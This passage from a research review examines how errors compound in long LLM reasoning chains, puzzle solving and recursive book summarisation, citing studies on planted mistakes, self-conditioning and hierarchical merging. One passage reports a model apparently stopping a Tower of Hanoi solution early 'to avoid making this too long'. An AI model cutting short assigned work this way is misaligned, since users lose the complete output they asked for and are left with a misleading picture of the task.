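The two limits depend on assumptions about error rates, independence and recovery. The layer data support only the assumption that recovery is rare, and only for multiplication.

The layer data can't show that the error rate is constant. They give local errors as a share of all nodes in a layer, but a local error can occur only at a node with correct inputs, and these nodes become scarcer in later layers. This share could therefore fall even if the steps were becoming less reliable. A proper test would measure local errors as a share of the nodes with correct inputs. It would also need to account for the different work done in each layer, since adding long partial products is harder than multiplying two digits.

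Results from other tasks are evidence against a constant error rate per step. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the error rate of reasoning models rose from about 0.04 percent on questions of depth 3 to 0.78 percent at depth 7. A constant rate per step would have given about 0.09 percent at depth 7.

Errors at different steps are also not independent, though this may matter little within a single solution. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested models on puzzles that require a series of exact operations and found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. As an illustration, if a model erred on 3 percent of steps after a correct step and 9 percent after a wrong one, 22 percent of its 50-step solutions would be free of errors, compared with 20 percent if errors were independent and had the same average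 rate.

Errors that cluster on hard questions can have a much larger effect. Suppose a model never erred on half the questions, erred on 4 percent of steps on the other half, and never recovered from an error. After 50 steps, 56 percent of its chains would still be right, compared with 36 percent if the error rate were 2 percent per step on every question. A growing share of the correct chains would be on easy questions, so the error rate among them would fall.

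The strongest evidence against the theory concerns recovery. Even in the layer data, the many restoration errors in the puzzles and the list task don't fit a tiny c. A more direct test is to plant a mistake and see whether it reaches the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, made one step wrong, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

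With planted mistakes, Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, gave a wrong final answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3 percent on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9 percent on especially hard reasoning tasks. The mistakes were changed numbers or operations in the mathematics problems and false statements in the other two sets. The difficulty of the task mattered far more than the kind of mistake. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5 percent of cases on the school problems, while changed numbers did so in 64.5 percent of cases on hard multi-step arithmetic.

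When the model recovered, it often did so without mentioning the planted mistake. On the school problems, 94.5 percent of the continuations ignored the mistake and carried on with the right reasoning. A reader who saw the mistake would have expected a wrong answer.

These figures cover everything after the planted mistake, so they don't give c directly. If five steps remained and the model made no new errors, a failure rate of 40.9 percent would imply a chance of recovery of about 0.16 per step, the value in the table's last column and 160 times the 0.001 used in the example. The true figure for a model's own mistakes may well be lower, because a gap in knowledge that causes a mistake can also keep the model from noticing it, while a planted mistake doesn't come from such a gap. Jia and Mu also used only questions that the model had already answered correctly.

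Models trained to reason at length recover from errors more often. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, planted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text in the reasoning of nine such models, on problems that all nine could solve. They sampled eight continuations after each disruption, and for most kinds of disruption the majority of the eight were right on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more reliably. Some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

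Disruptions early in the reasoning did more harm than late ones. A constant c would produce the opposite, because an early mistake leaves more steps in which to recover. This may be because a model near the end has already written many correct results, which can expose a late mistake or make it irrelevant.

When models make mistakes on their own, they recover mostly by abandoning a line of work. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped which steps led to which others in solutions by three reasoning models, and used another model to judge whether each step was right. Of the wrong steps, 79.6 percent did not feed into the final answer, 14.4 percent contributed to a wrong answer and 6.0 percent to a right one. Most of the errors that did feed into an answer therefore contributed to a wrong one, as the theory predicts. Models also explicitly corrected some earlier steps,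 and the share of correct steps rose from 64 percent before these corrections to 84 percent after them.

In all these tests, the model could reread the question and its earlier steps. A node in a decomposition tree may receive only its own subquestion and the subanswers, like the person who adds up the transit costs without seeing the construction bids. Such a node has much less to check a wrong subanswer against, so its chance of correcting the error may be closer to the small values in the theory than to those measured in single written solutions.

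## Accuracy over long written solutions

The theoretical limit for chains assumes that late steps in a solution are as reliable as early ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task whose length is almost its only difficulty. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model is then given words from the dictionary and keeps a running total of their values. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct totals for "apple", "chair", "apple" are 12, −18 and −6.

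The researchers distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). In this task the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the facts, so the model only has to execute.

They scored the models in two ways. Task accuracy, a strict form of root accuracy, is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given step. Step accuracy is the share of steps that follow correctly from the model's previous total. Unlike node accuracy, it also counts steps that start from a wrong total.

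By the independence baseline, a model with step accuracy p has a task accuracy of p^t after t steps. It falls to a share s after

t = ln s / ln p

steps. Task accuracy then reaches 50 percent after about 34 steps if p is 0.98, 69 steps if p is 0.99, and 693 steps if p is 0.999. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a small gain on a short test, but it lets the model work ten times as long before it is more likely than not to have made a mistake.

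### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues tested open models on the task, using Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to reply immediately with the new total. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent task accuracy within 15 steps, which implies an average step accuracy of at most about 95.5 percent.

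The first step is easier than the rest, since adding a number to zero takes no arithmetic. But step accuracy kept falling in later turns. The cause could be the growing length of the text or the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured step accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, were almost perfect at turn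 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell so quickly, because a run counts as failed from its first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes of its own to imitate. After that mistake, self-conditioning makes further errors more likely, so returning to the right total is less useful.

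Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Models not trained to reason this way still showed the effect when prompted for a chain of thought. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for right answers makes a model less likely to continue whatever came before. Another possible reason is that the Qwen3 models' reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in their context, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment planted mistakes only in earlier turns, so it doesn't show how a mistake partway through the current reasoning affects the steps after it.

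Hiding old turns helped models without reasoning too. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. This suits a running total, where the model needs only the last value, but many tasks depend on information from much earlier. Asking models to check their previous total worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first, then ran out of room for text sooner because of the checks. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

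If a node in a decomposition tree receives only its own subquestion and subanswers, it may benefit in the same way, because its input doesn't include a long record of mistakes that it might continue.

Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs by AI agents to look for the same pattern. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures rest on judgement and have no comparison runs without the earlier mistakes, so they are much weaker evidence than the results from planted errors.

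### Longer runs with written reasoning

In another experiment, the models received a whole list of words in one turn and replied with the total. The researchers searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words when they answered at once, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed more than 100. The strongest models of 2025 went further:

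| Model, with reasoning | Longest list | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

The last column assumes independent errors and no corrections, so the true error rates may be higher.

A model also doesn't have to add a list of numbers in one long chain. It can add small groups and then add the group totals, which makes a wider and shallower tree. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2 × 2 matrices, which the models had to multiply in a fixed order. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written steps, but they handled much longer series with reasoning.

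Another experiment in the same paper kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. It is one of the few experiments that change how finely a task is split without changing the task. No single split worked best for every model. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either very small turns or very large ones.

Other benchmarks use harder steps than adding two numbers. *R-Horizon* builds long tasks by joining existing problems so that they depend on one another. Each problem in LongCoT, a 2026 benchmark, is a graph of interdependent subproblems.

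### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution is a decomposition tree. To move ten disks, move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the nine on top of it. Each nine-disk problem splits in the same way, and so on down to single disks. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then

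M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked models for the full list of moves and checked each move with a simulator. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was almost perfect on five disks but scored near zero on eight or more. R1 scored 18.2 percent on eight disks before its accuracy collapsed at nine. The models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, although they were mostly far below their 64,000-token limit.

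The models failed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps consistently, as well as finding a solution.

A sudden collapse is what the independence baseline predicts for this puzzle, however. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the accuracy. With a constant accuracy of 99.5 percent per move, the predicted scores are:

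| Disks | Moves | Share of solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

R1's score of 18.2 percent on eight disks likewise predicts only about 3 percent on nine, so a score of zero in 25 attempts would be unsurprising. The collapse alone therefore doesn't show that the models stopped reasoning at a certain puzzle size.

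The position of the first error is harder to explain with a constant error rate. On ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first wrong move within about 100 moves. An error rate of 1 percent per move would explain that, but it would give only 73 percent accuracy on five disks, where the model was almost perfect. On 12 disks, the model sometimes failed before move 50. Yet the first 31 moves for a taller tower are the same as those that solve the five-disk puzzle, except that two pegs may swap roles. The model was therefore less reliable at moves it could make correctly in a smaller puzzle.

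Sinha and colleagues interpret the results as a failure of execution. The models made many correct moves before going wrong, so they seem to have had the right plan. This would also explain why including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The most widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. One of its objections was that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution needs 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution 82,000, more than the 64,000 available. The limit can therefore explain failures on 13 or more disks but, as Lawsen acknowledges, not on eight or nine.

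Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early instead. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some short answers, but not wrong moves near the beginning. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255. They also removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

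Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model was given ten attempts at each size and still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

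The researchers took this as evidence that the difficulty came from the puzzle's structure rather than the length of the output. But asking for a few moves at a time doesn't reduce the total number of moves, and one error can still make the solution wrong, so accumulated errors could cause much the same failure.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the general procedure, but not that they could carry it out without mistakes, as the original test required. A system that can run programs doesn't need a model to write out the moves.

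Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was stronger. Several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues had included versions with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and had counted the models' answers to them as failures. They later dropped these versions but argued that their main finding stood because the models already failed with three pairs, which take 11 crossings.

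That finding did not hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzle has a simple solution of 197 crossings, in which two pairs cross and one pair returns until everyone is over. Pairs never separate, so no one breaks the rule. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although those solutions are much shorter. The number of steps can be a poor guide to difficulty when the tasks differ.

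The main surviving result is that reasoning models from early to mid-2025 made wrong moves in the Tower of Hanoi long before they ran out of room for output.

### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested models on a version of the puzzle that required almost no planning. They asked for only the first c moves with ten disks, and gave the models a rule for working out which disk to move based on the move number. They also labelled the disks in random order so that the models could not reproduce a memorised solution. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 fell as c increased, and eventually collapsed.

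Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant error rate per token did not fit results like these. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent for longer than a constant rate predicts, then fell faster. They propose that a transformer puts slightly too much attention on irrelevant tokens, that these small errors add up as the text grows, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold.

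Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, r, describes the amount of noise. The other, q, is roughly the number of directions in which an error can push the model towards a wrong token. In the simplest case, q = 2, the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. The following example sets both formulas to 90 percent at length 100:

| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
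|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 81% | 44% |
| 400 | 66% | 13% |

A model that does well at length 100 can fail at length 400 even if it approaches the problem the same way. Someone who assumed a constant error rate would overestimate its accuracy fivefold.

The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit when the prompt specified one method. A good fit doesn't establish the cause, because the researchers chose r and q separately for each model and task, and a version in which noise grows more slowly with length fitted about as well.

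An attempt to reduce the noise provides better evidence for their explanation. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash do multiplication by first rewriting each number as a polynomial, so that every digit was labeled with its place. Its accuracy rose above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt, as one would expect if Flash had been confusing similar tokens.

All three models in this study reasoned before answering. The Qwen3 reasoning models tested by Sinha and colleagues did not repeat mistakes from earlier turns, so avoiding self-conditioning between turns may not be enough to keep accuracy constant in a long answer.

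Splitting the work can prevent the collapse if the system also corrects errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a separate agent, so no model had to produce a long solution. For each move, it collected answers until one led by a set number of votes, and it discarded replies that seemed unreliable.

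A small increase in the required lead can greatly improve accuracy. Suppose that each vote is right 99 percent of the time, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong move. If the system requires a lead of k votes, the wrong move wins with probability about (1/99)^k. The system would then complete all the moves without error only 34 percent of the time with a lead of three, but 99 percent of the time with a lead of four. However, voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

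Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split the puzzle, but into segments of several moves and without a vote. Their system still failed at about eight disks. The two systems differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

### Nested logic and arithmetic

A Tower of Hanoi solution is a long list of moves, so the puzzle can't show whether nesting is harder than length. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, Zhiyuan He (2026) varied the two separately, using expressions such as (1 AND 0) OR 1. Length is the number of operators, and depth is the number of levels of nesting. Despite the title, the experiments used small GPT-2-style models trained only for these tasks.

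For the first experiment, a model learned to evaluate true-or-false expressions with at most five operators. It then had to evaluate longer and deeper ones, where guessing gives 50 percent:

| Depth | 5 operators | 7 operators | 10 operators | 13 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 98% | 57% | 62% | 56% |
| 6 | – | 54% | 54% | 58% |
| 7 | – | 48% | 51% | 52% |

Among expressions of the same length, accuracy fell steeply as depth increased, with an average correlation of −0.92. The average correlation between accuracy and length was only −0.21 among expressions of the same depth. Zhiyuan He concludes that depth is by far a greater obstacle than length.

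The correlations exaggerate the difference between the effects of depth and the number of operators. At depth 6, accuracy was already close to chance, so additional operators could hardly reduce it. At depth 4, where accuracy was higher, going from five operators to seven lowered it by 30 percentage points. Adding operators beyond seven reduced accuracy only a little more, though, while adding depth brought it down to chance.

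A shortage of layers may be part of the reason. In readings of the model's internal state, the answers to deeper expressions appeared in later layers, while adding an operator without increasing the depth did not require another layer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models with eight layers did almost exactly as well as models with four, up to depth 10. The models had trained only on shallow expressions, so the additional layers may not have learned to continue the calculation.

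The proposed remedy is to solve the expression from the inside out. One small model, the locator, marks every piece that is ready to evaluate. Another, the replacer, replaces each marked piece with its value. The system repeats both steps on the shorter expression until one value remains. For example, (2 + 3) × (4 × (1 + 1)) becomes 5 × (4 × 2), then 5 × 8, then 40. The number of passes equals the depth of the expression, regardless of how many pieces each pass evaluates.

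The models were trained on expressions up to depth 5 and tested on expressions up to depth 12. On arithmetic with three-digit numbers, the accuracy of a model that answered directly was close to 0 percent by depth 8, while accuracy with the repeated passes fell much more slowly. On true-or-false expressions at depth 12, accuracy was 66.7 percent with the passes and 51.8 percent with direct answers. If the models guessed whenever they could not solve an expression, they solved about 33 percent with the passes and 4 percent without them.

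The system still lost accuracy at every depth beyond those it was trained on, because a mistake in one pass becomes part of the input to the next. Accuracy also depended on how each pass was carried out. When a single model had to find and replace the innermost pieces in one operation, it took the same number of passes, but its accuracy fell to zero by depth 8.

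## Quality lost at each level of recursive summaries

A summary leaves out information even when every sentence in it is true, because it has to be shorter than its source. In a tree of summaries, the final text can therefore repeat a mistake from a lower level or lack something important that a lower level dropped. A logical expression, by contrast, has one correct value, which each level of evaluation either preserves or gets wrong.

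The best-documented case is OpenAI's book-summary experiment of 2021, in which Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into short pieces, and the model summarised these and then its own summaries, level by level. A typical tree had four levels:

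| Height | Summaries per book | Input to each summary | Maximum length of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | about 20 | 10 to 13 summaries from height 0 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | about 3 | up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | the summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens |

The figure of three summaries at height 2 is calculated from the other figures. The researchers aimed to shorten the text by a factor of 5 to 10 at each level, though the top level usually had less to compress. A final summary of 384 tokens covers about 120,000 tokens of text, or about 300 tokens of text for each token of summary. The model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to provide the story so far.

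### Scores for single nodes and whole books

Raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, taking their length into account. To test whole-book summaries, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 percent scored 5, but the model's summaries were on average much worse than the human ones.

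The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the model's work at any single level of the tree. Both results can be true because raters compared the summary at a single node only with the text the model had received, but compared the whole-book summaries with the book.

If each of the four levels keeps 90 percent of the important content in its input, each summary looks good to its rater, but the final summary contains only 66 percent (0.9⁴) of the book's important content.

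Raters who check one node at a time can also miss mistakes. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. Only the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, and the model summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A rater with only the passage might accept this. One level up, a rater would see only the summary and have no reason to doubt it. Every node could therefore score well even if the final summary included the mistake.

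Wu and colleagues attribute the lower whole-book scores to errors that build up from level to level. This is plausible, but the raters may also have been stricter after spending more than 12 hours on a book and writing their own summary of it. The scores also don't show which levels reduced quality the most.

The researchers considered letting raters consult the original text at every node, which would have made the node scores a better guide to the final summary. They decided against it because the model could not read enough text at once and because it would have made the raters' work harder.

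### Training the higher levels

The inputs were worse at higher levels of the tree because the model was summarising its own summaries. Raters also agreed less often about which of two summaries was better when they found the input less coherent. The model learned from these comparisons, so its feedback was less reliable at the higher levels.

Training also changed the model's lower-level summaries, so the higher levels received text unlike what they had trained on. Wu and colleagues did not measure this effect systematically, but they generally found that more training on the leaves led to better-rated summaries one level up.

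"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" compares training on the full tree with training on its first subtree (the first height 1 summary and the 10 to 13 leaves below it). The two approaches gave whole-book summaries of similar quality, so the model could apply what it had learned from the lowest two levels to the levels above, but training on those higher levels brought no overall gain. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

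One possible reason is that only about a third of the full-tree practice was on leaves, which make up about 90 percent of the nodes. The best full-tree model did better than the subtree model at the higher level but worse lower down, and its book summaries were about as good. The last full-tree model was worse at every level. The researchers had no good explanation for this and could not rule out a bug, so the comparison is weak evidence that higher levels are inherently harder to train.

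### Errors and omissions

Readers of the summaries most often complained that the model confused characters. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a car crash kills Finn, who then watches over her family as a ghost. In one summary, the crash kills Finn's friend Mo, who later watches her mother at a wedding. The readers gave that summary 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy.

The next most common complaint was that the model left out important information. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The tree itself makes some omissions likely, because a node can summarize its own input well and still leave out details that matter to the whole book. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and growing resentment between two characters may consist of details too small for any chapter summary.

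Wu and colleagues also tested how much information the summaries kept by having a separate model use them to answer questions from NarrativeQA, a question set about books and film scripts. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence in an answer matches a reference answer. The model scored 21.0 when given the joined summaries from one level below the root, and 18.5 when given only the root summary.

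The last summarising step therefore removed information needed to answer the questions. But the root summary is also shorter than the text it replaces, so even a perfectly accurate one would probably have scored lower. The size of the summarising model affected the score more than this last step did. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries instead of the 175-billion one, the score was 17.0, even with the longer text from one level down.

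The model's prior knowledge may hide some of the loss. GPT-3 answered NarrativeQA questions very well without any summary, presumably because it knew many of the books. It could also add remembered facts to its summaries. When the researchers changed the characters' names in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. A correct fact in the root summary of a famous book may therefore come from the model's memory rather than from the lower-level summaries.

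Telling each node what to look for made a large difference. The researchers added the question to the prompt at every node, with an instruction to answer it or else summarise the relevant information. In a sample of 100 questions, they judged 29 of the final answers correct, compared with 10 when the tree had summarised the book without knowing the question. (Some questions seemed to be about a different book, so a perfect score was not possible.)

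This suggests that many omissions happened because the nodes had no information about what would matter later, rather than because the tree was too deep to carry the information. The drawback is that the system has to process the whole book again for each question. Trees that split a question into subquestions already give each node a specific question to answer, so they may lose less through omission than trees of general summaries.

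### A model of loss by omission

Rong He offers a formula for how much a tree loses by omission. Suppose that a node with b findings in its input passes on each one with probability C × b^(−δ). Here C is the chance that it passes on a finding that has no competition, and δ describes how quickly that chance falls as the input gets more crowded. In a tree of depth k with N findings at its leaves, each node combines N^(1/k) inputs, and each finding has to pass k nodes. The share that reaches the root is

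(C × N^(−δ/k))^k = C^k × N^(−δ).

The crowding term, N^(−δ), does not depend on the tree's depth. With more levels, each node has fewer inputs but each finding passes through more nodes, and the two effects cancel out. Each extra level therefore multiplies the share of findings that survive by C.

Rong He estimated C from 550 searches that each returned a single result to a research agent. The agent mentioned the result in its next turn 57 percent of the time. With that value, a tree of depth 2 would keep 57 percent of the findings that a flat tree keeps, a tree of depth 3 would keep 33 percent, and a tree of depth 4 would keep 19 percent.

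These are predictions from one kind of step, not measurements of whole trees. They may exaggerate the loss because an agent that ignores a useless search result loses nothing of value. The formula also assumes the same C at every level, although a subagent's report is very different from a search result.

### Merging in a tree or updating a running summary

Researchers now call Wu and colleagues' approach hierarchical merging, even when the model has no special training for it. The main alternative is a running summary, which the model updates after reading each new piece of the book. The updates form a chain instead of a tree, so information from the first chapter has to survive every later update.

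Each merge may lose information or introduce a false statement, so the risk to a piece of content grows with the number of merges it goes through. With 64 pieces, merging in pairs puts each piece through log₂ 64 = 6 merges, whereas adding one piece at a time puts the first piece through 63. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) applies this reasoning to merging retrieved documents.

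Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, compared the two methods on 100 recent books with an average length of 190,000 tokens. Their score is the percentage of sentences in a summary that contain nothing confusing, as judged by GPT-4:

| Model | Length of each piece | Hierarchical merging | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 tokens | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 tokens | 84.2 | 67.0 |
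| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 tokens | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 tokens | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |

The two rows for Claude 2 are close to a direct test of depth, since they use the same model and books. An average book has about 93 pieces of the shorter length and three of the longer. For the running summary, using the longer pieces removed about 90 updates and raised the score by 12 points. The score for hierarchical merging did not improve, although its tree also became much shallower, so the extra levels of merging did no visible harm to coherence. The running summary's lower score with shorter pieces may be due to the difficulty of each update as well as the number of updates, because the model had to decide at every step what to add, drop and rearrange.

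Coherence is only part of quality. Human annotators marked 353 problems in GPT-4's merged summaries and 840 in its running summaries. Most were people, events or motives that the summary mentioned but didn't explain, such as an unidentified "mysterious man". A summary can avoid such problems by leaving those details out. In direct comparisons, the annotators preferred the running summary's level of detail 83 percent of the time and the merged summary's 11 percent, although they preferred the merged summary overall by 54 percent to 44. Neither GPT-4 nor the annotators checked the summaries against the books, so a clear but false sentence would have counted as good.

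### Faithfulness to the source

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, did compare summaries with their sources. They tested hierarchical merging against a single pass over the same text, using Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They also tried giving the model key sentences from the original at each merge, either alongside the lower summaries or in place of them. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model on 194 novels:

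| Method | Overlap with an expert's summary | Consistency with the novel | Correct claims, one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 35.2 | 57.9 | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical merging | 42.2 | 57.8 | 59.1% |
| Merging, with source sentences added | 45.6 | 58.5 | 72.7% |
| Merging source sentences instead of summaries | 23.5 | 59.7 | 48.8% |

The scores in the first two columns were computed automatically. Overlap counts the facts that the summary shares with the expert's, and consistency estimates how well the source supports the summary. For the last column, the researchers checked by hand each claim in the summaries of one novel.

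With the stronger model, hierarchical merging captured more of what the experts considered important than a single pass did, with almost no change in consistency. With the 8-billion-parameter model, merging raised overlap from 33.2 to 37.8 but lowered consistency from 60.7 to 55.8. The stronger model could apparently merge summaries with less loss of consistency. The comparison somewhat favours merging, because the single pass had to cut off any text beyond 128,000 tokens and the novels averaged 133,000.

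Adding source sentences helped because the model could check the lower summaries against the original. Source sentences alone were a poor substitute for summaries because they drew the model's attention to minor details like casual dialogue. The improvement in correct claims from 59.1 to 72.7 percent is uncertain because it may be a difference of only three claims. Both percentages fit totals of 22 claims per summary.

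Ou and Lapata scored only the finished summaries, so their results don't show which level the mistakes came from. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses the terms root, branch and leaf for book summaries, but they refer to levels of detail in the content, not steps in a merging process. Of the faithfulness errors it reports, 95 percent were statements with no basis in the source, and 5 percent misrepresented something in the source.

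### Summarising once or repeatedly

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that when a system discards the original, the harm from repeated summarising grows faster than the number of rounds. Each round loses more information, and a mistake in one summary can affect what goes into the next. A system that can return to the original should largely avoid this. The paper notes that common tests of AI memory don't measure how errors grow over many rounds.

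Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the quality lost by summarising once from the quality lost by summarising summaries. Models played text games with hidden rules and scored from 0 to 5. The rules fitted into a 300-character note, and models given such a note by the designers nearly always did well.

In the basic version, eight agents played one game each, with the same rules but different starting positions. Each agent read a note of up to 300 characters from the agent before it, played, and wrote a new note based on the old one and its own game. Liu then changed one part of this process at a time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had these average scores in the last four games, for the ten sets of rules on which the basic version cost it the most:

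| What the player knew about earlier games | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, with one agent playing all eight games | 4.24 |

The basic version scored 2.59 points below the single agent. Repeated compression, in which each note is written from the previous one, caused 1.82 points of that loss (70 percent). Compressing the record once caused 0.82, and changing agents did not lower the score. Repeated compression caused 82 percent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra but only 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record. Across all 56 sets of rules, GPT-6.1 Sol lost much less, 0.64 points in total, of which repeated compression caused 0.39.

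Most of the loss came from omission. By the fifth game, about 50 percent of the facts were correct in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes. About 6 percent of the facts in late notes were wrong, and the rest were missing. A correct fact stayed correct in the next note 89 percent of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14 percent of the time.

With these rates (ε = 0.11 and c = 0.14), the formula for chains from Dziri and colleagues predicts that the share of correct facts will settle at c/(c + ε) = 56 percent, close to the observed level. But the players could recover missing facts only because each one played another game. A node that merges book summaries without seeing the book gets no new evidence. If each merge also kept 89 percent of the facts and recovered none, only 70 percent of the facts in the leaf summaries would remain after three levels.

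Longer notes helped in the game experiment. GPT-6.1 Sol's score in the basic version rose from 1.65 to 3.83 when the notes had 1,500 characters instead of 300, probably because they had room for observations that nobody could explain yet. Instructions to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and still open, made little difference.

The loss in a book tree may be smaller than in these chains, because a single passage can state a plot event outright, while many of the hidden rules became clear only after several games. Themes that emerge over many chapters are more like the hidden rules, and Wu and colleagues expected their tree to miss such themes.

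### Accuracy by depth with human judges

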